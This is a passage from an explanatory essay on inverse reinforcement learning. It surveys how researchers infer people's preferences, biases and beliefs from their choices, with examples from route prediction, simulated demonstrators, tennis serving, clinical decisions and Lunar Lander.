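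The reported improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is in exact matches, meaning test trips where the route with the highest computed reward was the traveller's route from start to finish. The baseline minimised predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For car journeys worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or about 16 per cent of the starting figure. The 24 per cent is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in their trial cities, where exact matches rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent. The overlap between predicted and actual routes, a more forgiving measure, rose from 0.69 to 0.72 for cars worldwide. These figures don't measure whether travellers arrived sooner or enjoyed the journey more.

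The model clearly improves prediction, but it is less clear how much of its reward function describes what travellers want. Most of the parameters are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road. In the trial cities, a neural network that scored roads by general properties, such as travel time, surface and speed limit, raised exact matches for cars from 42.7 to 46.3 per cent. Adding the individual adjustments raised them to 50.3 per cent, so more than half of the gain came from learning which roads people take without learning why.

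One of these adjustments is for a road in Nottingham. The map wrongly marked it as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed, and the old system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Training gave the gated stretch a large positive reward, which cancelled the mistake and produced the right route. The reward corrects a map error that no other part of the model could correct, and doesn't reflect a preference for the gate among drivers.

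The data also came from people who were using the app's navigation at the time, so some of the recorded routes may reflect the app's suggestions. Before training, the researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, to improve the quality of the data. Many of those trips were no doubt recording faults or wrong turns, but others may have been drives that people took for pleasure. The researchers treated these as mistakes too, because they looked inefficient. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after this filtering, some of the learned rewards do not reflect travellers' true preferences.

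### Errors or unseen wants

Suppose a driver takes the valley road on 73 per cent of days and the hill road on the rest. An analyst who assumes a noise scale of 1 infers that the valley road is worth 1 more to the driver than the hill road, and sets the values at 1 and 0. A navigation company has to decide whether the car should always take the valley road.

If the hill days are errors, the driver currently gets 1 on 73 per cent of days and 0 on the others, an average of 0.73. Always taking the valley road would raise the average to 1.

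If the hill days reflect wants that the analyst cannot see, the driver has been choosing the better road every day. Perhaps there was a parcel to collect, or the evening light was good. The average value of the driver's choices is then

$$\sigma \log \sum_a \exp(v(a)/\sigma) = \log(e + 1) \approx 1.31.$$

This is higher than 1 because the driver takes each road on the days when it is the better choice. The unseen term for a chosen option averages $-\sigma \log P(a)$, which is 0.31 on valley days and 1.31 on hill days. Adding the ordinary values, 1 for the valley road and 0 for the hill road, gives 1.31 in both cases, so hill days are as good on average as valley days. If a car always takes the valley road regardless of the unseen terms, those terms average zero over all days, and the driver's average falls from 1.31 to 1.

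The disagreement grows with the amount of randomness:

| Noise scale | How often the driver takes the valley road | Average value if the rest is error | Average value if the rest is unseen wants | Average value if the car always takes the valley road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.56 | 3.30 | 1 |

When people choose almost consistently, it hardly matters why they occasionally do something else. The reason matters more when their choices are close to random, because choosing for them could then help them a good deal or deprive them of most of what they have.

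Both explanations may be partly right. Suppose the driver responds to unseen wants on some days and is prone to error on the others, with a noise scale of 1 in both cases. The driver takes the valley road 73 per cent of the time on either kind of day, so we can't use the overall frequency to work out how common each kind is. Yet automatic routing helps only if the driver responds to unseen wants on fewer than about 46 per cent of days.

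Researchers make different assumptions about where the randomness comes from. According to Rawat and Rust, economists attribute it to rewards the researcher can't see, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, treats it as error. Maximum-entropy methods can amount to assuming that people like variety for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would. Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay derived the formula by assuming that people can find out which option is better, but that doing so takes effort. Such people use their attention sensibly, but someone who already knows the answer could still help them.

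The company can't work out which explanation is right from how often drivers make each choice, because the formula is the same in every case. It could instead record more about each day, such as the weather and the driver's errands. If the hill days become predictable, the driver probably had reasons for them. It could also give drivers more time to decide, or fewer distractions, which should reduce errors but leave an errand as important as before. Raising the stakes would be a poor test, because it makes people more consistent under either explanation. The company could also tell drivers what they had done and see who turns round. Finally, it could set people a goal to pursue, so that most of the remaining randomness would be error.

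Sequences of choices give further evidence about where the randomness comes from. Suppose a left turn leads to a single road home and a right turn leads to a fork between two roads, and all three routes are equally good. A driver who expects to have some reason, unseen by the researcher, for preferring one road at the fork benefits from keeping both available. In the economists' model, this driver takes each route a third of the time and so turns right on two thirds of trips. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the driver judges each turn by the best route that follows and turns right only half the time. Barnes and colleagues tried both approaches, as well as a mixture that considers every continuation for the first ten steps and only the best route after that. In the trial cities, the most detailed versions matched 50.1, 49.9 and 50.3 per cent of car trips respectively. These differences are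 too small to support much of a conclusion about drivers' minds. Even a large difference would only count against particular models, since a researcher could always propose another pattern of error that produces the same turns.

Whether the hill days are errors is a factual question about the driver, but where evidence is missing, analysts can easily answer it from their own values. Someone who thinks the point of a journey is to arrive will tend to see the hill road as a slip, while someone who loves the view will assume the driver had a reason. They can agree on the 73 per cent and on the formula and still disagree about whether the car should take over. The economists' assumption is more respectful, but it rules out mistakes before anyone has looked for them.

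### What remains unknown when the model is true

Suppose the noisy-choice model is exactly right and the analyst knows every frequency. Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{v(a) - v(b)}{\sigma}.$$

The frequencies therefore reveal only differences in value relative to the noise. A driver who cares ten times as much about everything and is ten times as erratic would behave identically. Adding the same amount to the value of every option in a state also leaves the frequencies unchanged, so they do not show whether the driver likes being at that junction. With two states and two actions in each, there are four unknown rewards and only two independent frequencies.

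For sequences of choices, there is always a reward function that fits. With the noise scale set to 1, it gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability, $\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. If later states had no effect on the current choice, the value of a state would be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of these rewards. Those exponentials are the action probabilities, which add up to 1, so every state has a value of 0. Later states therefore have no effect on the choice, as assumed, and the formula returns the original probabilities. This reward function closely resembles the one in the greedy pair, in which the student wants to do exactly what they do.

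The log-probability reward can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Suppose a student finds writing and going out equally pleasant, but writing leads to a submitted paper, which is worth 1. On the evening before a deadline, the student writes with a probability of 73 per cent. The log-probability reward fits this behaviour by assigning a higher value to writing itself than to going out, and no value to a submitted paper. If the submission website breaks down, writing no longer leads to a submitted paper. Under the true reward function, the probability of writing then falls to 50 per cent, but the log-probability reward still predicts 73 per cent.

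Rawat and Rust show that this is one member of a large family. Writing $\gamma$ for the weight on the next period and $h$ for any function that assigns a number to each state, the reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s') \mid s,a] - h(s)$$

produces the same behaviour as $r$ in the original environment, where $s'$ is the state that follows. The added terms move credit between an action and its consequences.

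Economists usually solve this by choosing a baseline action in every state and assuming that its reward is known, often zero. If the analyst also knows how the environment works and how much the person discounts the future, the choice frequencies then determine all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong baseline fits past behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people will do in new conditions. If an analyst sets the reward for going out at zero every evening, but going out is more fun on Fridays, the analyst will infer that the student dislikes writing on Fridays.

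Some baselines are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read serialised fiction online and can stop after any chapter. Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for stopping at zero, both at the time and afterwards, and measure the appeal of each chapter against that. This is plausible if readers who stop have much the same alternatives whichever chapter they have reached. Using zero for prediction requires no judgement about what is worth reading. It would matter ethically if someone used the numbers to decide which readers were better off, because the comparison would assume that everyone's life away from the book is equally good.

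Observing behaviour in more than one environment can replace some of these assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Van der Laan and colleagues (2026), among others, have shown that some forecasts can be made without fully determining the rewards, because they are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust also cite two studies, one of them the study of serialised fiction, in which researchers fitted a model of this kind to the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

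### When people do not choose this way

Nobody thinks the noisy-choice model is exactly right, so it matters which errors in it lead to wrong inferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which departures from the model are harmless. If a person might take any action but is most likely to take the best one in every state, an analyst who uses the model will still correctly identify the best policies, however the person distributes the remaining choices. The analyst will rank all the other policies correctly only if the model's sole error is in the noise scale. For example, if someone picks the best of three options half the time, the middle one 20 per cent of the time and the worst 30 per cent, the analyst will identify the best option but rank the worst above the middle one.

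This result also shows that, on the error interpretation, an analyst counts a choice as a mistake because it is rare, and whatever the person does most often in a given state must be what they want most there. That works for missed turnings, but it fails for a student who wants to write but goes out on most evenings when the deadline is far off. The analyst would wrongly infer that the student prefers going out on those evenings.

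Skalse and Abate also find that none of the standard models is safe if the analyst is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or about how actions lead to outcomes. Their criterion is strict, since it demands exactly the right set of best policies, and they expect small errors like these to do less damage. But their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

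*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction changes the person's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere else, a pattern that real biases are unlikely to follow.

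Their optimistic result requires people's choices to respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the numbers that describe the true and inferred rewards, $D$ measures the average gap between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. In experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a game called Lunar Lander, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. The guarantee is weak when $c$ is small, however, and the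 proof assumes that a single reward function fits best, which sets aside all the ambiguities of the previous section. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that breaks the regularity condition.

Many researchers just set the rationality coefficient, which determines how much noise the model assumes, to 1, and this is a common source of error. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that assuming people are more consistent than they are does more harm than assuming they are less so. Suppose someone whose true coefficient is 1 chooses five times between options worth 1 and 0. About one time in eight, they will pick the worse option more often than the better one. If they pick it three times out of five, a program with the correct coefficient will give odds of 2.7 to 1 that the values are the other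 way round, which a few more choices could overturn. With a coefficient of 5, the odds are 148 to 1. A coefficient that is too low mostly makes the program slower to reach a conclusion.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating the coefficient from tasks in which people pursue a known goal. In their simulations, this helped with people who cared too little about the future and with people who attended only to the most intense moments of an experience. It did not help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen, and in general it worked much less well than using the correct model of the bias. In a study of seven people, it improved what the program learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for simple comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This estimate measures error on assigned tasks.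 When people pursue their own goals, they may also have wants that the analyst cannot see, so their choices may look more random than the estimate implies. The program would then assume too much consistency, which is more damaging than assuming too little.

Fitting the noise scale cannot correct for a bias that always pushes choices in the same direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who plan only a few steps ahead and so walk to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. A program that assumes noisy choice infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. Across their simulations, wrongly assuming noisy choice harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did when the program modelled them correctly.

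*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, 2017) describes a similar failure. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person would do the task at once or not at all, since waiting only makes things slightly worse for her. After six days of delay, a program that assumes noisy choice infers with high confidence that Alice does not care about the task. When she does it, the program's estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started, because the program now treats her behaviour on all nine days as noise.

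They also imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A program that assumes this person enjoys boring work will correctly predict their behaviour on 99 of the 100 days. A program that accounts for the goal, but is slightly wrong about how the work contributes to it, may well predict fewer days correctly.

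## Learning a person's biases from tasks with a known goal

An analyst who knew how a person errs could allow for those errors when inferring what the person wants. The analyst can learn how the person errs from tasks with a known goal. In such a task, the analyst knows both the reward function $R$ and the policy $\pi$ in the equation $p(R) = \pi$, so only the planner $p$ is left to learn. The analyst can then use that planner in a task where the goal is unknown and solve for $R$.

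Suppose a man is playing a board game for points. A short cut has a 1 in 10 chance of a fall that loses him 20 points, so it is worth taking whenever it saves more than 2 points. He takes it only when it saves more than 6, as if the chance of a fall were 3 in 10. On an icy street, where his chance of slipping is also 1 in 10, he will walk up to 12 minutes further to avoid the ice. An analyst who assumes that he judges risks correctly will infer that a fall is as bad for him as 120 minutes of walking, while one who has watched him play will assume he treats the risk as 3 in 10 and infer 40 minutes. The second figure is better only if he misjudges ice the same way he misjudges the game, and if he was really playing for points.

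### A test on simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested this strategy on simulated demonstrators. They assumed that a demonstrator uses the same planner in sufficiently similar environments. This is not enough, because a planner that always pursues the opposite of what the demonstrator wants could also satisfy this assumption. They therefore also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the analyst knows the reward function for some of the tasks.

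Shah told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that he could not formally define "the same planner" in the first assumption. A rule that prescribes different methods for different environments is technically a single planner. In practice, the assumption is that one fairly simple planner covers all the tasks. The researchers imposed it by using a single neural network, since such networks tend to learn simple rules.

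Each task was a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty, and moves sometimes did not go as intended. Of the six basic demonstrators, one was optimal, two overvalued the near future, one could see only a few steps ahead, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one underestimated it. Shah and colleagues also made a noisy version of each and gave their algorithms 8,000 demonstrations from each of the twelve.

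The first algorithm learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations whose rewards are known, then freezes it and infers the rewards behind the other 1,000. The second algorithm has no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner on 7,000 simulated examples, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit all 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by having a perfect planner pursue it and measuring how much of the attainable true reward the planner collected.

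The table gives averages over the demonstrators. The last column shows how often the inferred planner and rewards together predicted a demonstrator's next move after the grid's walls changed.

| Method | Reward, all twelve | Reward, six without noise | Reward, six with noise | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 87% | 47% | 59% |
| Assume noisy choice | 79.7% | 75% | 85% | 59% |
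| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Start near optimal, then learn both together | 86.4% | 87% | 86% | 61% |
| Learn both together from an arbitrary start | 2.6% | 3% | 3% | 69% |
| Assume optimality, with exact planning | 71.9% | 96% | 48% | 24% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model. Knowing some of the rewards improved on the near-optimal start by about three percentage points, much less than Shah had expected.

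The method with the arbitrary start illustrates the impossibility theorem. It predicted the demonstrators' moves better than any other method, yet the rewards it inferred were the worst of all and almost useless. Better prediction, even in new environments, is therefore poor evidence that an analyst has separated the planner from the reward.

The network also planned only approximately, which reduced its performance. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact model of optimal planning recovered 98.1 per cent of the attainable reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, though they expected better neural planners to reduce the loss.

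The exact model averaged only 71.9 per cent over all twelve demonstrators because its assumption about their behaviour was often false. It treated random moves as deliberate, and recovered just 8.7 per cent from two of the noisy demonstrators. The network that assumed optimality did equally badly on those two, so approximation did not cause the poor results.

The exact model did very well on the demonstrators that were biased but not noisy, which suggests that these grids were a mild test of bias. Shah told Filan that success depended mainly on identifying the square with the highest reward. A demonstrator that reaches that square by a foolish route still reveals which one it is. Assuming optimality should do much worse in human problems where the bias affects the destination as well as the route.

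The experiment also doesn't specify how close to optimal people are assumed to be. The near-optimality assumption only sets the network's starting point, and as Filan pointed out, how far the network then moves from it depends on technical settings such as the length of training. To measure how close to optimal people are, researchers would have to compare behaviour with a goal, so they would again need tasks in which the goal is known.

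### What a known bias can reveal

Shah and colleagues did not test real people, which they call a core limitation. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan explain why such a test is difficult. Checking an inferred reward requires knowing what the participants really want, and any method of finding out makes its own assumptions about their biases. If those assumptions are wrong, the experimenters may never notice.

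Their own simulations give a reason to keep trying, because a bias that the analyst understands can make behaviour more informative. If a perfectly rational person always chooses tea over coffee, the analyst learns that the person prefers tea, but not by how much. If the person instead follows the noisy-choice model with a known noise scale, the analyst can infer the strength of the preference from how often they choose coffee.

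Chan, Critch and Dragan found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their rewards, so watching them did not rule out any of the four. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared about it a lot. Watching them narrowed the four possibilities to about two.

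The analyst needs a precise model of the bias to benefit fully. But in many of the simulations, an analyst who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree still did better than one who assumed noisy choice. Assuming noisy choice was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether. Learning biases from known-goal tasks is therefore worthwhile even if the measurements are rough.

### Tennis players and the goal of winning

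Professional tennis seems a good candidate for such a task, since the rules define winning and players are well paid for it. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied how elite players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that each player wants to win the service game, the series of points in which one player serves. If both players respond to each other as well as possible, every direction should give the server the same chance of winning, since otherwise the server could gain by using the better direction more often.

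For most of the elite players tested, the chances were unequal. Anderson and colleagues calculated that Rafael Nadal could exploit the differences to raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that Djokovic would not adapt. They do not advise players to try this strategy, because a receiver would eventually adapt. Part of the gain comes from the scoring system, which magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 per cent of games.

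To explain the lost wins, Anderson and colleagues inferred what the servers believed about their chances of landing each serve and winning the rally that followed. They compared three models, in which the server plans for the whole game, the current point or only the current serve. Among ten pairings of server and receiver, the point model fitted best in four, the serve model in three and the whole-game model in one. In the other two, a purely descriptive model did better than all three. The whole-game model could usually explain the choices only by assuming the servers were too pessimistic. It implied that Nadal would win 64 per cent of his service games against Roger Federer, but he won 79 per cent. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers optimise well enough but have mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths.

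Different combinations of foresight and belief could produce similar serves, so knowing the goal was not enough to identify the planner. The researchers chose between these combinations by requiring one set of probabilities to explain both where players served and who won the points. This is a sensible use of independent evidence, but it counts against any explanation in which a server's beliefs are far from the truth, so a far-sighted server who was badly mistaken would be hard to detect.

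The bias may also be smaller than these results suggest. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to what the theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result to a more powerful test, which includes serves to the body and lets the choice of direction depend on the score and the two previous first serves.

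A more basic difficulty is that winning may not be all that players want. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used data from the same project to study how much risk players take when they serve. A risky serve is more likely to win the point outright, but also more likely to miss. Earlier researchers had found that players do not strike quite the right balance, and had treated the difference as inefficiency. Dupuy instead assumes that players are perfect maximisers who may enjoy winning a rally more than winning with a single shot. In this model, a player maximises

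$$P + (\beta - 1)K,$$

where $P$ is the chance of winning the point, $K$ is the chance of winning it through a rally, and $\beta$ is how much the player values a rally win compared with a single-shot win. If $\beta$ is 1, only winning matters.

Dupuy's estimate of $\beta$ was above 1 for 119 of 151 players, and clearly so for 76 of them. Giving up this enjoyment would raise a player's chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by about 33,000 dollars. On this account, players accept these losses because they enjoy serving cautiously, whereas the same caution would be a mistake if winning were their only goal.

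Dupuy supports the first reading with players' remarks about enjoyment and the fact that top players spend about 90 per cent of their training on rallies. This evidence is weak, since players may practise rallies because they are difficult. Showing players their own winning percentages for safe and risky serves would be more informative. A player who was mistaken about the odds should start taking more risks, whereas a player who loves rallies has no reason to change.

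*Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) describes an experiment in which college players named the spot they were aiming for. The researchers measured each player's accuracy and calculated the best place for that player to aim. The stated targets were too aggressive, but the serves tended to land farther inside the service box, much closer to the calculated best. An analyst who took the stated target as the goal would call these serves inaccurate, even though they were better placed than the stated targets if the goal was to win.

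All four studies use a task whose goal is supposedly known, and none takes the second step of inferring an unknown goal with the learned planner. An error about the first goal would matter most at that step. Suppose a player enjoys rallies, but an analyst assumes the player cares only about winning and so concludes that the player is too cautious. If the player then chooses safe investments, the analyst will correct for this supposed bias and infer that the player actually wants more risk.

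### Goals and standards that the analyst supplies

An analyst can avoid guessing the goal by openly choosing a standard. In Jarrett and colleagues' inverse decision modelling, the analyst fixes the reward function, instead of inferring it as usual, and infers how the person falls short of it. They illustrate the method with two simulated doctors, using a standard on which a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times as bad as a right one is good. Both doctors diagnose a disease after two positive tests, when the standard calls for three. One overreacts to the evidence, while the other reads it correctly but acts on less of it than the standard requires.

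Ordinary reward inference treats both doctors as rational and infers that they care less about wrong diagnoses, with ratios of 2.7 and 2.6, so it cannot tell them apart. Inverse decision modelling can distinguish them when the ratio is fixed at 3.6. This would be useful to a hospital, because the first doctor needs help with interpreting tests and the second with deciding when to stop.

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They set the cost of a brain scan at 1 and the value of becoming more than 90 per cent certain at 2.5. By this standard, clinicians seemed much less optimistic, meaning less prone to overrate what the evidence showed, when the patient was over 75, female or at genetic risk. But the standard doesn't account for fear, so a clinician who ordered fewer scans because some patients found them frightening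 might also look biased.

They call the fixed reward function the investigator's "ought-to-be" ideal and describe the inferred biases as an "as-if" interpretation, not a claim about what happens in a clinician's head. This is reasonable for an audit, since a hospital is entitled to decide what its scans are for. But someone who used these biases to infer what the clinicians themselves want would be relying on the hospital's view of what clinicians ought to want.

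Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, leave the goal open and ask the analyst to supply something else. They assume that several people share one true reward function, and that the analyst can state for each person $k$ a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best achievable total. They then keep every reward function that satisfies

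$$\operatorname{Reg}(\pi_k, R) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every person } k.$$

Suppose two players are trying to reach the same square, which is either red, green or blue. The first ends up on red half the time and green half the time, and the second ends up on blue half the time and green half the time. The analyst assumes that each player fails at most half the time. The goal cannot be red, because the second player would always fail, and it cannot be blue, because the first player would always fail. It must therefore be green, even though each player reaches it only half the time. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that imperfect people can together reveal the right rewards, even if none of them comes close to the best behaviour, provided that their behaviour covers enough of the possibilities.

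This method needs no theory of how people make errors, but the result depends on the limits the analyst declares. No square is left if both players are said to fail at most 40 per cent of the time, but red becomes possible again if the second player is allowed to fail always. The proof assumes that the limits never exclude the true reward. An analyst might base them on exam results or skill ratings, but these measure how well people do at goals already specified. The assumption that everyone wants the same thing also suits a factory task better than a choice of career.

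### Jobs, diets and friendships

Researchers could test whether people carry their biases from one task to another by learning a planner from one game and using it to predict errors in a second game with an agreed goal. If the predictions were accurate, people with different ideas of the good life could accept the result. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that biases carry over strong, because people may have special rules of thumb for different kinds of task. A planner learned from a game is therefore more credible when applied to another game than to decisions about marriage.

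Researchers need other evidence to establish what the goal was. Rawat and Rust give chess as an example of a known reward, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Those values follow from the rules, but a player may have a different goal, such as a grandmother who hopes to lose to a six-year-old. Paying people to pursue a goal helps, though they may still want to finish early or look clever. Filan suggests paying them in lottery tickets, because two tickets should be exactly twice as good as one. This follows from expected utility theory, so the design would assume that people treat chances rationally, which a study of biases may be trying to test.

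The official goal of a job is usually the employer's. If an analyst assumes that a salesman wants to maximise sales, the hours he spends chatting with customers who never buy look like bad planning, but the salesman may simply like those customers. His manager and his wife could agree about how he actually spends his day and still disagree about whether he is making a mistake, because they have different views of the day's purpose.

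Dieters often announce their goal, which is good evidence that they want to lose weight but not that they want nothing else. In the interview, Shah suggested that a program should not conclude that someone doesn't care about health because they eat cake. Filan replied that people can care about how long they live and still eat some cake. If the analyst makes weight loss the known goal, every slice counts as an error, and the learned planner will include a bias toward eating cake when the person may simply like it.

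Friendship usually has no goal that anyone could write down as a reward function. An analyst who chose one, such as hours spent together or favours returned, would be deciding what friendship is for. Otherwise, the analyst would have to use a planner learned from games and paid experiments, and there is little reason to expect people to make the same errors with their friends as they do in those settings.

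## People act on mistaken beliefs and overlook options

An analyst can sometimes show that a person misunderstood the options even when the person's goal isn't known in advance. In a 2016 example from the economist Bernheim, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas, which she prefers to apples, so she picks the yellow box. If she looked again, she would take the red one, because she prefers apples to pears.

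Bernheim calls a judgement direct if it concerns things a person cares about for their own sake, and indirect if it concerns the means of getting them. Norma's ranking of the fruits is direct and her ranking of the boxes is indirect. He claims that behavioural economics has found fault only with indirect judgements. He argues that an economist who objects to a direct judgement merely has a different opinion about what makes a good life. If he is right, an analyst can correct people's errors about means and accept their ends as given.

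To avoid circularity here, the analyst must define a mistake without referring to the person's true preferences. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of the options and their consequences conflicts with information available to them, and if they would have chosen another option had they understood correctly. Norma's choice meets both conditions. If she preferred pears to apples, it would meet only the first, because she would have chosen the same box with a correct understanding. Bernheim's other example is American visitors to Britain, who sometimes look only to the left before crossing the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right.

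The definition works well for Norma. Anyone can ask her what she thinks is in the yellow box, then open it and test the prediction that she will change her mind when she sees the pears. People with opposite views about fruit can agree on all this. The second condition is harder to check for the student who missed the deadline, because nobody has seen what that student does when given an accurate forecast.

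### Separating beliefs from wants

An observer who sees only that Norma takes the yellow box cannot tell whether she likes pears or expects bananas. The problem is general. Suppose a person thinks that each possible state of the world $s$ has probability $b(s)$, and picks the action $a$ with the highest expected reward, $\sum_s b(s)R(a,s)$. For any other belief $b'$ that gives every state some probability, define a new reward function

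$$R'(a,s) = \frac{b(s)}{b'(s)}\,R(a,s).$$

Then $b'(s)R'(a,s)$ equals $b(s)R(a,s)$ in every state, so the new belief and the new reward lead to exactly the same choices.

Suppose a hotel guest will pay up to £2 to borrow an umbrella for the day. If he thinks the chance of rain is 1 in 10, getting wet is as bad for him as losing £20. If he thinks it is 4 in 10, getting wet is only as bad as losing £5. The true chance is 1 in 10 and the hotel charges £1. In the first case he should borrow the umbrella, because it saves him an expected £2. In the second case he should not, because it saves him an expected 50p.

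The usual solution is to assume that people's beliefs are accurate. According to Rawat and Rust, both economics and machine learning infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Any error in the assumed beliefs therefore causes an error in the inferred reward, as with the man on the icy street.

The analyst could instead measure the belief, by asking about it or by offering bets. If the guest would rather have £10 if it rains than a lottery ticket with a 3 in 10 chance of £10, he presumably thinks the chance of rain is higher than 3 in 10. This assumes that £10 is worth the same to him whether or not it rains, which is doubtful if he would need it for a taxi in the rain. Bets on a coin flip avoid this problem, since few people care how a coin lands. Bernheim cites work by Koszegi and Rabin, who showed that bets on repeated flips can in principle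 reveal both a person's mistaken beliefs about the coin and their attitude to risk.

A third approach is to give the person new information and see whether his choice changes. If the receptionist shows the guest a reliable forecast of 1 in 10, the most he will pay should fall from £2 to 50p if he had thought the chance was 4 in 10, and stay at £2 if he already knew it was 1 in 10. The analyst can also look for other decisions that depend on the same belief, much as the tennis researchers required one set of probabilities to explain both the serves and the points.

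### Mistaken beliefs about the controls

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used several tasks with known goals to infer people's mistaken beliefs about a machine's controls. They assumed that a user follows the noisy-choice model, but that the value of each action depends on what the user believes the controls do. Their program then searched for the beliefs that made the user's actions most probable.

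The program cannot infer what a user believes the buttons do from a single task. If the user is always trying to reach the same square, the program can explain any behaviour by assuming that the user thinks every button leads straight there. This explanation fails when there are many different targets, because the same button cannot lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the program to beliefs in which each button does something the real machine can do.

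They first tested the method on simulated users of a 7-by-7 grid, whose buttons did not do what the users thought. The program recovered the users' beliefs more accurately as the number of targets grew. It could then use those beliefs to infer rewards it had not been given, which a standard program that assumed the users understood the buttons could not do. A third program, which learned beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than the one that learned beliefs first, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

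Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person made 45 attempts with help from the program and 45 without. The program compared the unassisted play with versions of the game that had different physics. The players' commands made the most sense in a version that ran more slowly than the real game, so players seemed to underestimate gravity. To help, the program calculated where a player's command would have taken the craft in the slower game and fired whichever thrusters would take it there in the real one.

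With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Without help, they slightly agreed on average that they understood the game's physics (4.58) but strongly disagreed that they had avoided crashing (1.17), as one would expect of people with a mistaken belief.

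However, the players may have understood gravity and just been too slow. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how something works but plan with a simpler model because the true one is too demanding. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would also make the game easier for a player with slow reactions. Pausing the game and asking players where the craft will be a second later would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, the correction requires almost no judgement about what the players ought to want, although the researchers did assume that they wanted to land. With real people, the researchers used the learned beliefs only to guess where a player wanted the craft to go next, not to infer a whole reward function.

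The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same, which suits a practised player but not a beginner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They prove what an observer can learn under two assumptions about the viewer.

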